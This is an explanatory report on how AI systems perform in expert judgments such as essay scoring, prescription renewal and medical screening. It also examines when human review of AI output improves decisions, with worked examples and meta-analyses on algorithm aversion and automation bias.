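D is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay. E is the expected value of D if one set of scores were shuffled at random, which equals the sum of the two sets' variances plus the squared gap between their averages. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

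Suppose two readers score 100 essays. Both sets of scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so E is 4.5. The readers agree on 50 essays, differ by one point on 40 and by two points on 10, which makes D 0.8 and kappa 0.82. Now suppose a machine gives every essay exactly one point less than the first reader does. D is 1, E is 5.5, and kappa is again 0.82. By this measure, the machine agrees with the first reader as well as the second reader does, although it has marked down every student.

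The testing company ETS, which makes the GRE, has therefore used several thresholds together. Kappa between machine and human should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below kappa between two humans, and the average scores should be within 0.15 standard deviations of each other. The machine in the example meets the kappa thresholds but fails badly on the averages, which are 0.67 standard deviations apart. Passing every threshold shows only that a machine scores like the human readers, including any mistakes they share.

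The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that computers would grade the written answers on STAAR, Texas's standardized tests, saving $15 million to $20 million a year. The state hired about 2,000 human scorers that year, down from 6,000 in 2023, according to a summary of the Tribune's reporting on downes.ca. The Texas Education Agency says a computer scores every answer first and at least 25% then go to human scorers, whose scores the agency uses to monitor the computer scoring. Up to three-quarters of the answers therefore get only a machine score.

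School districts soon complained. The Dallas superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on the grade, were scoring zero on written answers. The state had also redesigned the test in 2023 to include more writing, so the zeros can't be attributed to the engine alone. In 2025, Dallas sent 5,420 tests for human rescoring and 35% received higher scores, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

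Higher scores on a third of the rescored tests don't prove that the engine was too harsh, because the district chose which tests to send and presumably picked those most likely to improve. Human readers also disagree with each other. In the invented example, a second reader would raise a quarter of the scores even if neither reader was biased. To tell whether the engine is at fault, the state would have to rescore random samples of both machine-scored and human-scored tests and compare how many scores rose and fell in each.

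After an annual review raised scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, the agency said in 2026 that the engine had graded none of the corrected answers, The Texas Tribune reported. They were short typed responses, such as a number or a word. The corrections raised one Galveston school's rating by six points, so scoring errors outside the engine can also have serious consequences.

### Prescriptions in Utah

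In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended in April. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

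The only measured results come from a period when doctors reviewed the AI's recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without that review, about 6 or 7 patients in every 100 would have received a renewal that the reviewer opposed. Nobody has published how serious those disagreements were, or how often two physicians would disagree about the same requests. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

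Reviewing 250 patients can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if the physicians found no dangerous renewals in that review, the true rate could be as high as 12 in 1,000.

### Where the machine has the last word

In the cases with good results, the AI answered a narrow question that somebody could later check, such as whether a scan needs a second reader or whether a patient needs an eye specialist. The researchers in MASAI and the US retinal trial also set the acceptable error before they saw any data. The Spanish trial shows why that is useful, since its higher recall rate counts as a failure however good its other results are.

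In these systems, the machine's decision was also final for only one kind of answer. When a retinal system reports disease, a specialist examines the patient and can correct a false alarm. Only the patients it clears depend on it entirely, so they are the ones to study. In the US trial it cleared 581 people, of whom 25 had more than mild disease. In Utah the riskier answer is "renew". In Texas, by contrast, every score the engine gives is final unless a human scorer happens to get the answer or the school asks for a rescore, which comes back weeks after the school year ends.

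### How accuracy drifts

An algorithm can become less accurate without anyone changing it. Brant and colleagues list changes in how staff take the pictures, in camera calibration and in the patients as possible causes. A change in patients also changes the share of positive results that are false alarms, as does moving from a test set with extra disease cases to ordinary screening. About half of the patients the Indian system flagged as severe had severe disease, but only about one in five would if the program expanded to younger people and 1% of them had it.

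Software updates also change results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the program, used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the update would therefore send more of the cancers to a second reader. MASAI's results come from version 1.7, so they may not apply to version 2.1, even though the update looks like an improvement.

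The fastest way to detect drift is to track the AI's scores. A center with MASAI's rate of top scores would expect about 72 of them in every 1,000 scans, give or take 16. If a new scanner raised that to 100, staff at a center that reads 50,000 scans a year could notice within about a week. They couldn't tell from the scores alone whether accuracy had changed.

To measure accuracy, Google's team samples about 400 photographs each quarter and has ophthalmologists grade them. This works well for false alarms but poorly for missed disease, because few patients are seriously ill. The Tamil Nadu sample contains 146 severe cases over about 18 quarters, or about eight per quarter. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 85%, a quarterly sample would still contain no missed cases about 27% of the time. Pooling several quarters makes a drop easier to detect but delays the result.

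Later outcomes are the most trustworthy check, but also the slowest. A program that screens 50,000 women a year would see about 78 interval cancers at the rate found in MASAI. A 20% rise would add about 16, which could be due to chance, and the full count would take two years.

Regrading also needs experts who still do the job. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that it is costly, and they believe theirs is the first large report of this kind for any approved AI device in ophthalmology. Texas still collects human scores by sending a quarter of its answers to people. An institution that replaces all its experts loses the readings that would have revealed a decline, so any estimate of what replacement saves should include the cost of continued expert checking.

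## Does a human check improve AI judgments?

Institutions that adopt AI often keep a person to check its answers, because two opinions seem safer than one. Whether the check helps depends on what you compare it with. Suppose a doctor gets 70% of cases right, an AI gets 85%, and the doctor with the AI's advice gets 78%. The advice improves the doctor's accuracy by eight points, and this gain over the human alone is called augmentation. But the AI alone is seven points more accurate than the doctor with its advice, so the synergy, which is the gain over the better of the two working alone, is minus seven points. A hospital that isn't allowed to run the AI unsupervised needs only augmentation to benefit from it. A hospital deciding whether to drop the doctor's check needs to know the synergy, which most studies don't measure.

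### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated update to that review from October 2026. The update covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and shares almost no studies with the first review.

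Both reviews measure effects in standard deviations so they can pool tasks scored on different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Human with AI, compared with the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
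| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

So AI helps people on average, but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison slightly favors the better one, because whichever scored higher in a small experiment may have been partly lucky. The effect of luck is largest when the two are about equally good, and it is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

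The 2024 average also combines two opposite results. The pair beat both the humans and the AI by 0.46 when the humans were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Institutions usually consider replacing their experts because the AI seems better, so the second result is the relevant one for them.

In one team's experiments, which used the same interface and the same kind of participants, adding a human check to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust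 the AI.

As an AI improves, a human check can go from improving accuracy to reducing it, even if the reviewer gets no worse. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer catches half of its 100 mistakes. The check improves accuracy as long as the reviewer wrongly overrules fewer than 50 of the 900 correct answers, or about 5.6%. If a newer AI is right on 980 cases, the same reviewer corrects only 10 mistakes, so the check reduces accuracy if the reviewer wrongly overrules more than about 1% of the correct answers.

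The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 review, pairs lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could be due to chance. Most expert assessments are decisions. The update found better results when the human and the AI did different parts of the work. It also found that people gained more when the AI explained its answers, whereas the 2024 review had found no such benefit. The researchers ran many of these exploratory analyses without adjusting for the number, so some of the patterns are probably due to chance.

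### How far to trust the automated update

Only 171 of the update's 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come from a test that included the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that studies of generative AI often ask how people feel about the tool, and that those measuring performance tend to compare only people with and without it. They suspect that researchers and journals assume the goal is to help people. That assumption makes sense where law or safety rules out full automation, but it leaves out the comparison with the AI alone, which could show that the person is unnecessary. The 171 effect sizes come from 54 experiments, and without the eight most unusual ones the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20.

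The 0.53 figure has a different weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

AI agents also did nearly all the reviewing. OpenAI models searched for papers, screened 15,495 records and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an Anthropic model checked another 30. The Anthropic model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers. Nobody has measured how many eligible studies the agents missed. The update's overall pattern is believable mainly because it matches the 2024 review, which people did by hand.

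### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on up to six difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. For each case, the physicians listed their three most likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers.

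The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it could have raised the doctors' scores much more than it did.

The size of the AI's lead is uncertain, since the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on the six cases. The 95% interval for its lead over doctors working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 through repeated testing, while the doctors got no training. Nine of the 25 doctors who received GPT-4 had used it once or never. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists other possible reasons, such as doctors sticking to their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

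*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a companion trial, tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Physicians with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it, although GPT-4 alone was only about eight points ahead of unaided doctors. A bigger lead for the AI therefore doesn't guarantee a bigger gain for the doctors using it.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found much better results when people could talk with the AI. They analyzed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people chatting with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

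The same researchers also analyzed a second experiment, in which the AI gave an answer with an explanation and people could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people working without AI. Most official checks resemble this experiment, since the reviewer sees a score or a recommendation and approves or rejects it. A hospital that wants synergy may do better to let its doctors question the system. But these were quiz questions, and GPT-4o left much more room for improvement than a model that gets 95% right alone would.

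### People who overrule risk scores

Courts and child welfare agencies have used risk scores for years while letting officials overrule them, so researchers can study real decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

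To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. They used lenient judges' defendants to estimate outcomes for people the judge had detained. Overall, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% could have done as well by overruling at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Stronger and weaker judges overruled equally often and for defendants with similar records, but they seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in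 which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

Two features of this court affect how far the result applies. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the usual defense that a judge was pursuing another worthy aim. But they usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which lasts under five minutes. Judges who question defendants at length may learn more useful information.

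The result suggests letting only the good judges overrule the algorithm, but they would be hard to identify. Judges averaged about 110 overrides each in three and a half years, and the data can't show whether the defendants they detained would have committed misconduct if released. A court could more easily record the reason for each override and check which reasons predict misconduct.

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better, at least on fairness. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, using a risk score from 1 to 20. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that following the score alone would have led the county to investigate Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. With workers making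 the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers gave less weight to some facts that raised the score. GroupLens' piece of the same title (2022) describes a worker who looked at the parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and treated a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate, since accuracy also depends on how many children in each group are in danger. The score was better than the workers at predicting whether someone would report the child again or the county would place the child in foster care, the outcomes its designers had trained it to predict. Both outcomes depend on other people's decisions and are only proxies for harm. Cheng's team found that the workers were aiming at something different, so this comparison can't show whether the score or the workers were right about the children. The score also helped. Rittenhouse,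 in a study accepted for publication in 2026, found that introducing it reduced racial gaps in investigations and in removals of children from their homes.

Human discretion can also widen racial gaps. Albright found that when an algorithm recommended lenient bail, Black defendants were less likely to benefit than white defendants with the same scores. The bail and child welfare studies therefore don't support a general rule about whether human discretion is fairer.

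Officials sometimes largely ignore an algorithm's score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two equally good models from slightly different past data. The models gave 73% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores at random. Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

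This is partly reassuring, since admission didn't visibly depend on an arbitrary choice between two models. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the data can't rule out an effect of around one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions. Officers who ignore a score also gain nothing from it. The experiment can't show whether their judgment was better than the score, because admissions have no agreed correct answer and the models were trained on the officers' past decisions.

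Giving officials a risk score has had uncertain benefits across criminal justice. In *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention*, Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues pooled 22 studies of courts and agencies that adopted risk tools. Detention and reoffending both fell slightly, but neither result was significant once they excluded studies with a high risk of bias.

### When a second opinion can change the decision

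If a human check helps in some cases and does harm in others, the next step is to work out which cases should go to a person. Tests for residual expertise show whether an expert knows something the algorithm doesn't. But Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that this extra knowledge has value only if it would change what the institution does. Their measure, boundary regret, is the expected loss from sticking with the AI's choice after learning what the person thinks.

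Suppose again that a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, so the hospital should treat anyone whose risk is above 1/6, or about 17%. The AI puts one patient's risk at 15%, so the hospital would send the patient home. A radiologist could look at the scan first. The radiologist has a 20% chance of finding something that raises the risk to 40%, and an 80% chance of seeing a clear scan, which lowers it to 8.75%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two risks average 15%, as they must if the AI's original estimate was sound.

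If the scan looks clear, the patient still goes home, so the reading changes nothing. If the reading raises the estimated risk to 40%, the hospital treats the patient. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as five, sending the patient home would cause an expected 0.40 × 5 = 2 units of harm, and treating causes an expected 0.60 units, so the reading prevents 1.4 units. This happens 20% of the time, so the reading prevents 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 units of harm on average.

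Among 1,000 such patients, the radiologist would flag 200, of whom 80 are ill. The hospital avoids 80 missed cases, worth 400 units, and adds 120 false alarms, for a net saving of 280 units. The radiologist is therefore well worth consulting despite being wrong about 60% of the flagged patients. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the hospital would treat only patients whose chance of illness was above 50%. Consulting the radiologist would then be worth nothing, because only 40% of the flagged patients are ill.

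Now suppose a patient's estimated risk is 5% and the radiologist's reading could raise that estimate to 12% at most. That is still below the 17% threshold, so the patient goes home whatever the radiologist says, even though the reading makes the estimate more accurate.

Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting the person always equals the average boundary regret, because the possible new estimates average out to the old one. If the hospital would do the same thing after every possible answer, it can't expect to gain by asking. This value is an upper limit because the calculation assumes the hospital uses the person's opinion perfectly. Real reviewers may lose some of it through automation bias, accepting a machine's answer that their own information should have led them to reject.

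The test used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists and an AI model had read for five conditions, which gives 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. The answer key for each radiologist was the majority opinion of the other four. The table shows how the results changed with the penalty for each mistake.

| Worse mistake | Treat above | Correlation between improving the prediction and improving the decision | Strongest disagreements that didn't affect the decision |
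|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0.48 | 11% |
| Missed case, five times as bad | 17% | −0.05 | 28% |
| False alarm, five times as bad | 83% | −0.11 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10% of images on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. When false alarms were the worse mistake, the radiologist's reading changed the best decision for almost none of them. For 18 of the 25 pairs, the readings never changed the best decision, so the correlation in the bottom row comes from only seven pairs. The radiologists and their knowledge were the same throughout.

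### Choosing which cases to send

Institutions already use simpler ways to choose cases for review. The easiest, which needs only the AI's output, is to send people the cases in which the AI is least certain, meaning those with an estimated risk near 50%. But if the hospital treats everyone above 17%, it will treat patients near 50% unless a reader lowers the estimate a long way. Patients near 17% are more likely to benefit from a second look.

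Learned deferral goes further by training a second model to predict when handing a case to the person would lead to a better result. This can account for the person's strengths, but it requires past cases with the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. Boundary regret needs the same data to predict what the person might say and whether that would change the decision.

Shah and colleagues compared these rules by using each one to choose 20% of the chest X-rays for a radiologist to read. The table gives the harm avoided per 100 images, where a mistake of the less serious kind counts as 1.

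| How to choose the 20% | Mistakes equally bad | Missed case five times as bad | False alarm five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary regret | 16.4 | 19.1 | 0.3 |
| Risk closest to the treatment cut-off | 14.4 | 18.9 | 0.3 |
| AI least certain | 14.4 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Radiologist expected to improve the prediction most | 9.2 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Learned deferral | 7.0 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| At random | 7.6 | 10.9 | 0.1 |

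Boundary regret did best when missed cases and false alarms were equally bad. When a missed case was worse, it was hardly better than choosing the patients closest to the cut-off. That simpler rule needs no data about the radiologists and is probably the place for most hospitals to start. Learned deferral did no better than chance in the first column, though a different version of it came closer to boundary regret. The learned rule had only about 350 images to learn from for each radiologist and condition, which may be too few.

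The gains in this test are larger than a hospital should expect. Radiologists who read a random 20 of every 100 images fixed 7.6 mistakes, so the model must have been wrong on more than a third of the images by the radiologists' standard. Almost any check would improve results from a model that weak. The answer key also came from other radiologists, who may make the same mistakes as the reader. Every rule that weighs the harm of mistakes depends on estimating that harm correctly, so a hospital that underestimates the harm of a missed case will have its radiologists check the wrong patients' images.

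All these rules send the whole case to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose asking the person about only part of it. They divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI rates all ten, a person judges a few, and a formula combines the results.

An aspect is worth asking a human about if their judgment varies in ways that the AI's rating doesn't predict and that variation affects the final score. A large disagreement alone isn't enough. If the AI rates every paper's clarity one point too high, the formula can subtract the point without a human rating.

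They tested this on 3,408 past submissions to the ICLR conference by predicting each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5-mini's ratings alone, the typical error was about 0.70 points. It fell to 0.48 with human judgments on all ten aspects, and also with the AI's ratings plus human judgments on only three: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality and significance. Choosing the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers were most likely to disagree worked much less well.

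GPT-5-mini could not have done this job alone. When asked directly for a verdict, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. But it is a small, cheap model, and stronger ones might need human judgments on fewer or different aspects.

Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract human judgments from old reviews instead of asking reviewers directly. Those reviews also contained the scores that the formula was meant to predict, so the results are probably too good. When the team used one reviewer's text to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement from all ten. The team makes no claim about time saved, since a reviewer has to read the whole paper to judge any part of it.

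The method never selected ethics for human review, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. A rule that learns from past cases which aspects people should check will tend to miss rare problems, even serious ones, as Meehl's formulas missed the broken leg. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which aspects a person must always judge, and giving a random sample of cases a full human review. In their data, always asking a person about ethics added one question per paper and made almost no difference to accuracy.

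## Do people reject good algorithms or trust them too much?

People make both mistakes, and either one can make human review of AI less reliable. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is at least as accurate. The opposite mistake, automation bias, is accepting a machine's answer despite having better information oneself. Which mistake people make depends a lot on whether they have seen the algorithm make mistakes and whether the alternative is their own judgment.

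### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to play a business school admissions officer. Participants predicted the class percentile of real past students from eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model used the same facts to make the same predictions. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the outcomes (r = 0.53), but much better than the participants' did (r = 0.16).

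The researchers divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers, one saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

Four more studies varied this design. One showed everyone both sets of forecasts and tested different payment rules. In two others, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. In the last, people chose between the model and an earlier participant.

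| Choice | People | Average bonus from the model's forecasts | Average bonus from the human's forecasts | Fall in the share choosing the model after seeing both perform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or yourself, students | 361 | $1.78 | $1.38 | about 40 points |
| The same, with everyone seeing both | 206 | $1.77 | $1.09 | no comparison group |
| Model or yourself, airline passengers | 410 | $0.48 | $0.31 | about 13 points |
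| The same, repeated | 1,036 | $0.49 | $0.30 | about 15 points |
| Model or another person, students | 354 | $1.79 | $1.38 | about 24 points |

The last column compares people who saw both perform with people who never saw the model's forecasts. It is an estimate from the paper's chi-squared tests and assumes that roughly half of the people in each study chose the model.

Betting on the model paid more in every study. In the first, betting on oneself cost the average participant 40 cents out of $1.78, or 22%. Watching a human make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human.

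Some people who rejected the model had a decent reason. In the first study, 29 of the 90 people who saw both perform had matched or beaten the model over the 15 practice forecasts. But across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both had seen the model do better. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

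In the first study, confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale among those who saw it perform, while people's confidence in themselves stayed near 2.6. Those who saw the model perform were therefore about as confident in it as in themselves, and most people who were about equally confident in both chose the human.

People had also expected far too much of both the model and themselves. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They thought they would get 17 right themselves, when the true figure was about two. So part of the lost confidence was a sensible correction. But people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own still expected the model to get almost twice as many states exactly right as they would. Among participants who thought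 the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

### A little control goes a long way

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts made them more willing to use it. They told 288 people that a model for predicting high school students' math percentiles was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use the model's forecasts, compared with 32% when they had to take them unchanged or not at all.

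How far people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast, 71% chose the model whether the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% chose it when the limit was 2. On average, people moved the forecasts by only about half to two-thirds of the limit. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, because more of them used the model.

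The type of control people have over a model's forecasts seems to matter. An earlier draft of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues includes an airline study in which some people could move every forecast by up to five ranks, and others could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Both options raised use of the model from 47% to at least 75%. But people who could change ten forecasts by any amount made larger changes, so they ended up no more accurate than people offered the fixed model.

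The problem in courts and hospitals is that overruling an algorithm usually means replacing its answer completely. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant, for example, can't make a small adjustment to that decision. An institution could let experts shift the risk estimate slightly before applying the usual cut-off, so that their changes would affect only borderline decisions. Nobody in these experiments was a professional making real decisions, so the idea still needs to be tested in practice.

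People's wish to control forecasts may have little to do with whether an algorithm made them. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years after the first aversion paper, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They measured how far people move toward advice:

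weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully credit the number either to other people or to an algorithm. The weight on advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds would end up at about 172 with the algorithm label and 175 with the human one.

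People also gave an algorithm's advice more weight than human advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg's team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to give the human advice more weight.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were indifferent before seeing it perform. To test the role of self-regard, they reused the airline task without information on past performance. In that test, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. In the version from Dietvorst's earlier draft, people learned in advance that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average,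 and 47% chose it over themselves. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it fits the idea that people like algorithms until they learn that algorithms are imperfect.

Logg's team gave the weight task and three forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The public relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The professionals' forecasts were about as accurate as the public's when the advice came from people, but less accurate when it came from an algorithm, whose advice they mostly didn't use.

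This evidence against the experts is limited because it rests on three events and a borderline interaction (p = 0.042). It also shows a general reluctance to take advice more than a dislike of machines. That distinction may not matter much to a hospital or a court, since the advice goes unused either way. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions.

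### What hundreds of experiments show together

Two meta-analyses from 2025 try to explain why results differ so much. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, by Xin Qin and colleagues, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than people at each task and whether the task seemed to need personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

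The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks this down further. The averages below exclude eight outliers, whose removal makes the aversion slightly weaker. Positive numbers favor AI.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than people | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People sometimes turn to a human even when AI seems more capable. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives skin cancer diagnosis and movie recommendations as examples. For sales forecasts, people prefer AI. According to the article, people can also disagree about how personal a task is. A recruiter may think of ranking résumés as impersonal work, while the applicants consider it very personal.

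The four categories leave a lot unexplained. Even in the top left cell, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some tasks there would still produce aversion. Logg's attraction experiment also fits poorly, since predicting whom a stranger will like seems highly personal, yet people still gave more weight to the algorithm.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 effect sizes on consumer responses to AI, drawn from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion shrank to near zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. It was stronger in areas such as transportation and public safety than in business and management. Results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of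 new studies would find a preference for AI, even with the older studies included.

The two reviews disagree about robots, possibly because they cover different sets of studies. Qin's team found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, while *Not all AI is created equal* reports that people responded most negatively to robots. Qin's team also found that people appreciated AI more in what they said than in what they did, which matters more for AI that assesses cases. A survey in which doctors approve of a diagnostic tool may therefore overstate how often they will follow it.

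### Trusting the machine too much

Algorithm appreciation can also make judgments less accurate. In Logg's experiments, people gave the same number more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and they would have done so for a bad number too. One forecasting question asked whether a North American or EU country would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The advice gave a 12% chance, and it happened on December 29. Someone who started at 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.36. Moving 30% of the way toward the advice, the weight people gave human advice in the photograph experiment, would have worsened the score to 0.47. Moving 45% of the way, the weight they gave algorithmic advice, would have worsened it to 0.53.

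Logg and colleagues also describe two older studies with results opposite to Dietvorst's. In the first, people solving logic problems were more willing to accept an argument attributed to an "expert system" than the same argument attributed to a person. In the second, people kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes.

Language models seem to produce too much trust in some settings and too little in others. In one of Riedl and Weidmann's experiments, people given wrong AI answers with explanations did worse than with no AI. In the trial by Goh's team, doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that did far better on its own.

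Counting how often people accept wrong advice overstates automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake unaided. Suppose doctors working alone get 80% of a set of cases right, and a similar group gets 60% right after seeing wrong advice on those cases. The second group gets 40% wrong, but only 20 percentage points of that can count as automation bias, because the doctors working alone also got 20% wrong.

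Tests of automation bias can also make sensible people look gullible, because a good AI makes too few mistakes to study and researchers often need to plant wrong advice. For example, an AI might be right on 95% of ordinary cases but give planted wrong answers in half of the test cases.

| What the doctor does | Accuracy in ordinary use | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 80% | 80% |
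| Always follows the advice | 95% | 50% |

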